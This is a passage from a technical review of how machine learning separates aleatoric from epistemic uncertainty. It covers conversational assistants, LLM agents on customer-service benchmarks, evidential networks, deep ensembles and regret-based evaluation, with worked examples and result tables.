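Kirchhof and colleagues argue in part that researchers already use the terms in conflicting ways. Some take epistemic uncertainty to mean ignorance, and others take it to mean conflict among the candidates. Still others define it by distance from the training data, which gives no fixed answer for the trick coin. Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict too. When a straight line is fitted to a curve, some researchers count the leftover error as aleatoric because no amount of data will remove it, while others count it as epistemic because a better model would.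 Kirchhof and colleagues cite the 2021 survey for the first view, but the survey's f\* is not restricted to any model class, so the survey counts the error as epistemic. They also cite the high correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found, which are weaker evidence than they seemed in 2025.

Their argument about conversations is newer. Their example of an ambiguous request is a user asking when the first Harry Potter film came out, since the date depends on the country. Suppose the assistant assigns equal probability to the user meaning Britain or Germany. For Britain, it puts all its probability on the correct date, but for Germany, it splits its probability evenly between two other dates. Its probabilities for the answer are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. If Θ in the entropy decomposition stands for the true release dates, the conversation could go as follows.

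| Point in the conversation | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has made the request | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The user has said that they mean Germany | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The assistant has looked up the German date | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At first, 1 bit counts as aleatoric because even an assistant that knew every release date would not know which country the user meant. Asking the user which country removes that bit but doubles the epistemic part, because the user meant the country that the assistant knows less about. But if Θ also includes the user's intention, which the assistant can ask about, all 1.5 bits are epistemic from the start. If the user leaves without answering, the assistant can no longer reduce its uncertainty about the country. Kirchhof and colleagues draw here on Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who treat such uncertainty as epistemic until the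 modeller stops trying to reduce it.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman could answer that a follow-up question changes the setting, just as adding a column to a table does. Kirchhof and colleagues anticipate this reply. A chatbot's input is always a string of text, so a follow-up question changes the string but not the set of possible inputs. Fixing that set therefore does not settle which uncertainty is aleatoric and which is epistemic. One could also fix which questions and searches the agent may use, as Young's analysis suggests. That would make the labels definite, but in an open conversation any such list would be fairly arbitrary.

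Kirchhof and colleagues propose that researchers work on three problems instead. First, an agent should notice underspecification, where the user has left out a detail such as the country or hasn't made the task clear. Second, it should reduce the uncertainty through what they call interactive learning. The agent collects information to answer one request, whereas in active learning the aim is to improve the model in general. It also has to avoid tiring the user with questions. Third, the agent should express the remaining uncertainty in words. If the user doesn't name a country, an answer that gives both dates and explains why they differ is more useful than a single date with a confidence of 50%.

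To show that such work is needed, Kirchhof and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 recognized ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. That model is now several generations old, but the argument does not depend on this result, because a model that knew every release date would still not know which country the user had in mind. They also see continuing uses for the older approach, accepting the two categories for choosing training data and preferring numerical scores when another automated system receives the output.

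### Uncertainty over a whole interaction

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, keep the idea of reducible uncertainty but apply it to a whole interaction. They describe an interaction as a sequence of actions by the agent and observations, such as a user's reply or the result of a database search. With entropy as the measure, the uncertainties add up:

U(interaction) = U(request) + Σ [U(action) + U(observation)]

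Each term is conditional on what came before, and no turn can lower this sum. In the film example, the user's reply adds 1 bit because the assistant could not predict it, even though the reply makes a good answer possible.

Oh and colleagues therefore propose a different rule for turns in which the agent seeks information and its action is consistent with the evidence so far. On these turns, they reduce the uncertainty by the amount of information that the observation provides about the original request. An agent that books flights would reduce uncertainty by asking about dates or searching the timetable, and add to it by making the booking. The rule is still only a proposal, and the amount of information is hard to estimate.

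Their experiments show why simpler methods may not be enough. They ran GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with a simulated user, and averaged each of three standard uncertainty scores over the whole interaction. The scores ranked a random failure as more uncertain than a random success between 47% and 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. On the telecom tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed interactions than of successful ones.

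The same question arises for each step an agent takes. It may be uncertain about its next action because it doesn't know what to do or because several actions would work equally well. Oh et al. list distinguishing these two cases as an open problem.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, made a broader comparison, using five models on three τ²-bench domains and a separate benchmark of multi-turn tool use. They gave each interaction three scores: the first based on the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its actions, the second on the model's judgement of whether it had succeeded, and the third on how well the interaction agreed with three repeat runs. They measured how well each score separated successes from failures, again with 0.5 as chance.

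No method worked everywhere. Scores based on word probabilities depended heavily on how the turns were combined. For one model on the telecom tasks, averaging over all turns gave 0.73, while using only the first gave 0.23, far worse than chance. Of 240 results for this family of scores, 91 were below 0.5. One form of self-assessment scored between 0.75 and 0.85 on the separate benchmark, but between 0.23 and 0.66 on the airline tasks.

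When Bouchard and Chauhan took the best score of each type for every model and dataset, the averages were 0.63 for word probabilities, 0.69 for self-assessment and 0.71 for agreement between actions in repeated runs. Picking the best score afterwards makes all three look better than they would in use. The samples were also small, with 50 airline tasks, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

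Repeating the whole interaction seems to reveal more than repeating one step. When Bouchard and Chauhan kept the conversation fixed and resampled only the next action, the best score for GPT-4o mini on the airline tasks was 0.59. But repeating the whole interaction also varies the simulated user's replies, so disagreement between runs reflects the user as well as the agent.

None of these scores is designed to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, so the results do not show whether the distinction would help an agent. Bouchard and Chauhan also calculated every score after the interaction had ended and did not test whether an agent could use one to decide when to ask a question.

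## What Waegeman's later papers argue

Since the 2021 survey, Waegeman has kept the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty but disputed most of the methods meant to measure them. His first papers on the subject concern networks that output their own epistemic uncertainty. Later papers cover ensembles, Bayesian networks, and the tests that researchers use to compare methods.

### Training a network to output its uncertainty

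Evidential networks learn much like other classifiers, by minimizing a loss on labelled examples. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that this training does not make the spread of a network's second-order distribution reflect how much evidence the network had.

One common loss for a second-order distribution over a coin's bias is the log loss averaged over that distribution. If the coin landed heads in 6 of 10 flips, a spike at 0.6 has a loss of 0.97 bits per flip, while a distribution split evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, which has the same mean, has a loss of 1.10. Because log loss is convex, any spread around the mean raises the loss. The best output is therefore a spike, whether the coin was flipped ten times or ten thousand.

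To prevent this, developers add a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from the flat distribution. For the coin, with log loss in natural units, the best output is exactly the Bayesian posterior that someone with a flat prior would reach after 1/λ flips, regardless of the actual number of flips. If λ is 0.01, the output is as wide as 100 flips would justify, even if the data contain a million. Bengs and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty rather arbitrary. They note that λ could shrink as the data grow, but the developer would then be setting the uncertainty from outside.

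Those results covered only existing losses. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any other loss could work, and concluded that there seems to be no loss whose expected value is lowest only when people report their beliefs honestly. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who thinks every bias equally likely both expect heads half the time, so any given answer has the same expected loss for both. No loss can therefore favour a spike at one half for the first person and a flat distribution for the second.

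One of their theorems goes further and is wrong as stated. Under certain conditions, it also rules out losses for which the honest answer only ties for best. The Brier loss of the averaged prediction, with two classes, is a counterexample because it meets those conditions and the honest answer ties for best. But that loss ignores the spread of the distribution, so it is no use for training a network to express epistemic uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to start from a prior, as Bayesian methods do.

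In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens and colleagues (2024) compared the uncertainty estimates of evidential networks with the spread of predictions that comes from retraining on fresh datasets, and found that the networks did not represent this spread faithfully. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025), from the same group, evaluates methods that output a set of distributions. If the set contains the true distribution, some mixture of its members must be calibrated, so that, for example, events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. The test checks whether such a mixture exists, and allows the mixture to differ from input to input.

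### Errors that all ensemble members share

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman extended the criticism to ensembles and Bayesian networks in the position paper *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2026), which Paplhám and colleagues later drew on. The paper also brings back model uncertainty, which the survey had set aside. Jiménez and colleagues agree that a large network can represent the best possible predictor f\*, but argue that training on limited data often misses it systematically. Weight decay, early stopping and dropout, which developers use to prevent overfitting, all favour smoother functions. If the true curve has sharp peaks, the learned curves will tend to cut them off, whatever the dataset and random start. Jiménez and colleagues call this estimation bias and count it as model uncertainty.

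This bias also distorts the aleatoric estimate. Networks that predict a number often output a mean ĥ and a variance v, and developers train both outputs with the log loss of a Gaussian distribution. Let σ² be the true noise variance and f\* the true mean at some input. The squared error of the prediction there is on average σ² + (f\* − ĥ)², so the expected loss, apart from a constant, is

½ ln v + [σ² + (f\* − ĥ)²] / 2v

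Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives the variance that minimizes it:

v = σ² + (f\* − ĥ)²

The fitted variance v therefore includes the squared error of the predicted mean as well as the noise variance σ². If σ² is 0.01 and the predicted mean is off by 0.3, v is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, ten times the true noise variance.

Now suppose that every member of a deep ensemble is off by the same 0.3 in the same direction. Their means agree, so the variance decomposition gives an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.10 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0. The true noise is 0.01 and the regret is 0.09. The total is right, but nine tenths of it has the wrong label. Someone who relied on the label would stop collecting data at just the inputs where better predictions were possible. (A missing feature is a different problem, because it adds to σ² itself.)

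The derivation assumes that v matches the errors the network makes on new data. A network that has nearly memorized its training outcomes makes much smaller errors on them than on new data, so its variance estimate may be too low instead.

### Variance from the data and from training

Even without bias, an ensemble can miss part of the epistemic uncertainty. Predictions vary because a different sample of training data would have produced a different network, and so would a different random start on the same data. Jiménez and colleagues call these two sources data uncertainty and procedural uncertainty, and together they make up estimation uncertainty.

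Suppose two networks trained on one dataset predict 9 and 11, and two trained on another predict 13 and 15. The variance of all four predictions is 5. Of this, 1 comes from random initialization (the variance within each dataset) and 4 comes from the difference in data (the variance between the two averages, 10 and 14). All members of a deep ensemble train on the same dataset, so an ensemble trained on either one would have a variance of only 1.

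To measure the full variance, Jiménez and colleagues used an artificial problem with one input, where they could draw as many datasets as they liked. The true curve oscillates quickly with little noise on the left, and slowly with a lot of noise on the right. They drew 20 datasets and trained 10 networks on each from different random starts, for a reference set of 200. They compared the variance across these networks with the epistemic estimates of a ten-member deep ensemble and of other methods. The table gives averages over the test inputs.

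| Source of the variance | 100 training examples | 500 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 200 retrained networks | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |

With 100 examples, the ensemble showed about a sixth of the reference variance. On the left side of the curve, its predictions were also systematically wrong, but its epistemic estimate stayed low and its aleatoric estimate was far above the true noise. The reference variance, which comes from the retrained networks, does not include bias either. It fell as the data grew, even where the networks' average prediction was still far from the true curve.

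Jiménez and colleagues advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that could be reduced, and to check for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge. Their results support the first recommendation for deep ensembles but not for every method. With 100 examples, the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the posterior over a network's weights, gave estimates 50 to 100 times the reference variance, far too high to be lower bounds. They attribute such high values to the methods' failure to learn the curve from so little data.

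They also trained networks to predict the duration of about 1.2 million New York taxi trips. Since they could not draw new datasets, they split the data into 100 separate parts and trained five networks on each. The average variance of these 500 networks was about 0.013, of which roughly 0.010 was procedural, meaning it came from the random starts. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the data gave 0.008, close to the procedural part. The ensemble missed the variance due to the data, but here that was only about a quarter of the total.

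Bias also had little effect on the aleatoric estimate on average. The ensemble estimated the noise variance at 0.1222, compared with 0.1218 for reference networks trained on all the data. The gap was larger on trips where the model was more wrong, as the derivation predicts. But the reference networks may share some of the ensemble's bias, so the comparison could understate the effect.

These experiments are therefore good evidence that a deep ensemble's disagreement omits part of the epistemic uncertainty, but how much it omits varies a lot between problems. Measuring the omitted part takes hundreds of networks and either a known source of data or a dataset large enough to split.

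### Scoring methods by regret

Paplhám and colleagues avoid the retraining by calculating each model's regret from repeated human labels. They then test how well each method's epistemic score identifies the images with high regret.

To do this, they sort the images by the score, accept the least uncertain ones and calculate their average regret. They repeat this for every possible share of accepted images and average the results. They then rescale each result so that 0 means perfect sorting and 1 means random sorting. Some methods make better predictions than others, and the rescaling ensures that the final figure measures the quality of the uncertainty score rather than that of the predictions.

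They ranked fourteen methods in this way on CIFAR-10H and compared the ranking with those from the usual tasks. For out-of-distribution detection, they used "near" images, which resemble the training data, and "far" images, such as house numbers and textures.

| Task | What the ideal score measures | Correlation with the regret ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection | How much more common the input is in the other source than in the training source | 0.18 (near), 0.04 (far) |
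| Active learning | How much a label for this input would improve the retrained model overall | 0.18 |
| Selective prediction | The model's expected loss on this input | 0.96 |

The deep ensemble came first in near out-of-distribution detection and active learning but eighth on regret. SNGP, a single network designed to be less certain far from its training data, came third on regret but twelfth in near out-of-distribution detection. The regret rankings from different random seeds had a correlation of 0.93, so random variation in training does not explain the differences. But with only fourteen methods, a correlation of 0.18 is imprecise, and the true correlation could be moderately positive or moderately negative.

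Results on other data support the finding more strongly for active learning than for out-of-distribution detection. Across five further image datasets where the regret ranking was stable, its median correlation was 0.21 with detection and −0.06 with active learning. On a set of face photographs with several people's guesses of each subject's age, the correlation with detection rose to 0.64 for near out-of-distribution images and 0.47 for far ones, while the correlation with active learning was −0.08.

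### Why the tasks disagree

The second column of the table explains the disagreement. The ideal detection score depends only on how common the input is in each source, not on the labels or the loss. An out-of-distribution detector should therefore flag a photograph from an unfamiliar source even if the model's forecast for it is perfect and its regret is zero, but not a familiar kind of photograph on which the model is badly wrong and its regret is high.

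Active learning differs because a label matters for its effect on the whole model. An image may have high regret but be so unusual that labelling it improves few other predictions. Paplhám and colleagues tested this by choosing images to label according to their true regret, which no real system could know. Across five datasets, the retrained models' median accuracy was 0.2% lower than with random choice when every image came with all its human labels, and 4.0% lower when each came with only one label. On the face photographs, true regret did better than random choice. On both kinds of data, ordinary scores such as the entropy of the prediction generally did better than true regret.

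Depeweg and colleagues reported early success with mutual information in active learning. Mutual information is the expected regret, but it is also how much we expect to learn about the model's parameters from an input's label. Paplhám and colleagues show that it is the ideal score for choosing a single label if the aim is to learn about the parameters. Its success in active learning is therefore weak evidence that it identifies the inputs where the current model has high regret.

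Selective prediction gave nearly the same ranking as regret on CIFAR-10H, but only because of the data and models used. The ideal score for selective prediction is the total expected loss, which is the aleatoric part plus the regret. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up about 69% of that total, and ranking the images by regret gave almost the same order as ranking them by total expected loss.

Expected loss and regret can also rank images differently. Suppose people split evenly between cat and dog for one image, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The expected log loss is 1 bit and the regret is 0. For a second image, everyone says cat, but the model gives cat a probability of only 0.55. The expected loss is then 0.86 bits, all of it regret. A system meant to avoid losses should abstain on the first image before the second, while a system meant to find errors that a better model could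 avoid should pick out the second.

On Treeversity#6, one of the additional datasets, the networks learned from the full distribution of human labels. Regret fell to 23% of the total loss, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.25.

### Whether separate estimates help

In practice, a user may care about both total loss and regret. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best score for any such compromise is a weighted sum of the true aleatoric uncertainty A and the true regret E:

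(1 − λ)A + λE, with λ between ½ and 1

Here λ is the relative weight on regret. The score ranks inputs by total loss when λ is ½ and by regret alone when λ is 1. A method that estimated A and E well could therefore be used for any trade-off by changing only λ. This gives the distinction a practical use that does not depend on what "ignorance" means.

They tested whether current methods provide this benefit. For each method, they measured how far its scores fell short of the ideal across all the compromises, on a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 is random sorting. They compared the best single score (the aleatoric estimate, the epistemic estimate or their sum) with the best weighted combination of the two estimates.

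On most datasets this comparison cannot show much, because total loss and regret order the images so similarly that one score is nearly ideal for both. The two orders clearly differed on Pig and Treeversity#6. For the median method, combining the estimates reduced the gap by only 4% on Pig, to 0.40, and 9% on Treeversity#6, to 0.28, even though the researchers chose the weights on the test images, which favoured the combinations. A few methods gained more, up to 22% on Treeversity#6.

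This is more direct evidence against current estimates than the correlation between them, but it comes from only two datasets.

### Limits of the regret test

The regret test also has limits. CIFAR-10H has only about fifty labels per image, so the share of people who choose each label is an estimate. If 90% of people would say "cat", the share in a sample of fifty will typically be off by about four percentage points. People's answers also depend on how they see a small, blurry photograph, and the training labels may have been produced by a different process. The networks learned from one CIFAR-10 label per image, so part of their measured regret may come from the difference between the two ways of labelling.

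A high rank is also weak evidence that a method's predictions are good. The evidential network came first on CIFAR-10H, although Waegeman's earlier papers criticize how such networks learn. The ranking is compatible with that criticism because it uses only the order of the scores, while the criticism concerns whether the spread of the second-order distribution reflects the evidence. Before rescaling, the same network had the worst regret result of the fourteen methods, about seven times that of the best. Under the Brier loss, its uncertainty score ranked thirteenth.

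Finally, regret combines the effects of a limited model class, imperfect training and a shortage of data, so high regret on an image does not show whether more examples would help. Paplhám and colleagues found that average log-loss regret fell as they added randomly chosen CIFAR-10 examples, from about 3.2 bits with 2,000 labels to 0.85 with 10,000, and a network trained on 45,000 images reached 0.49. Much of the regret on that dataset was therefore due to a lack of data, but these averages do not show the cause of the error on any particular image. The retraining method of Jiménez and colleagues can separate some of the causes, but it requires training hundreds of networks.
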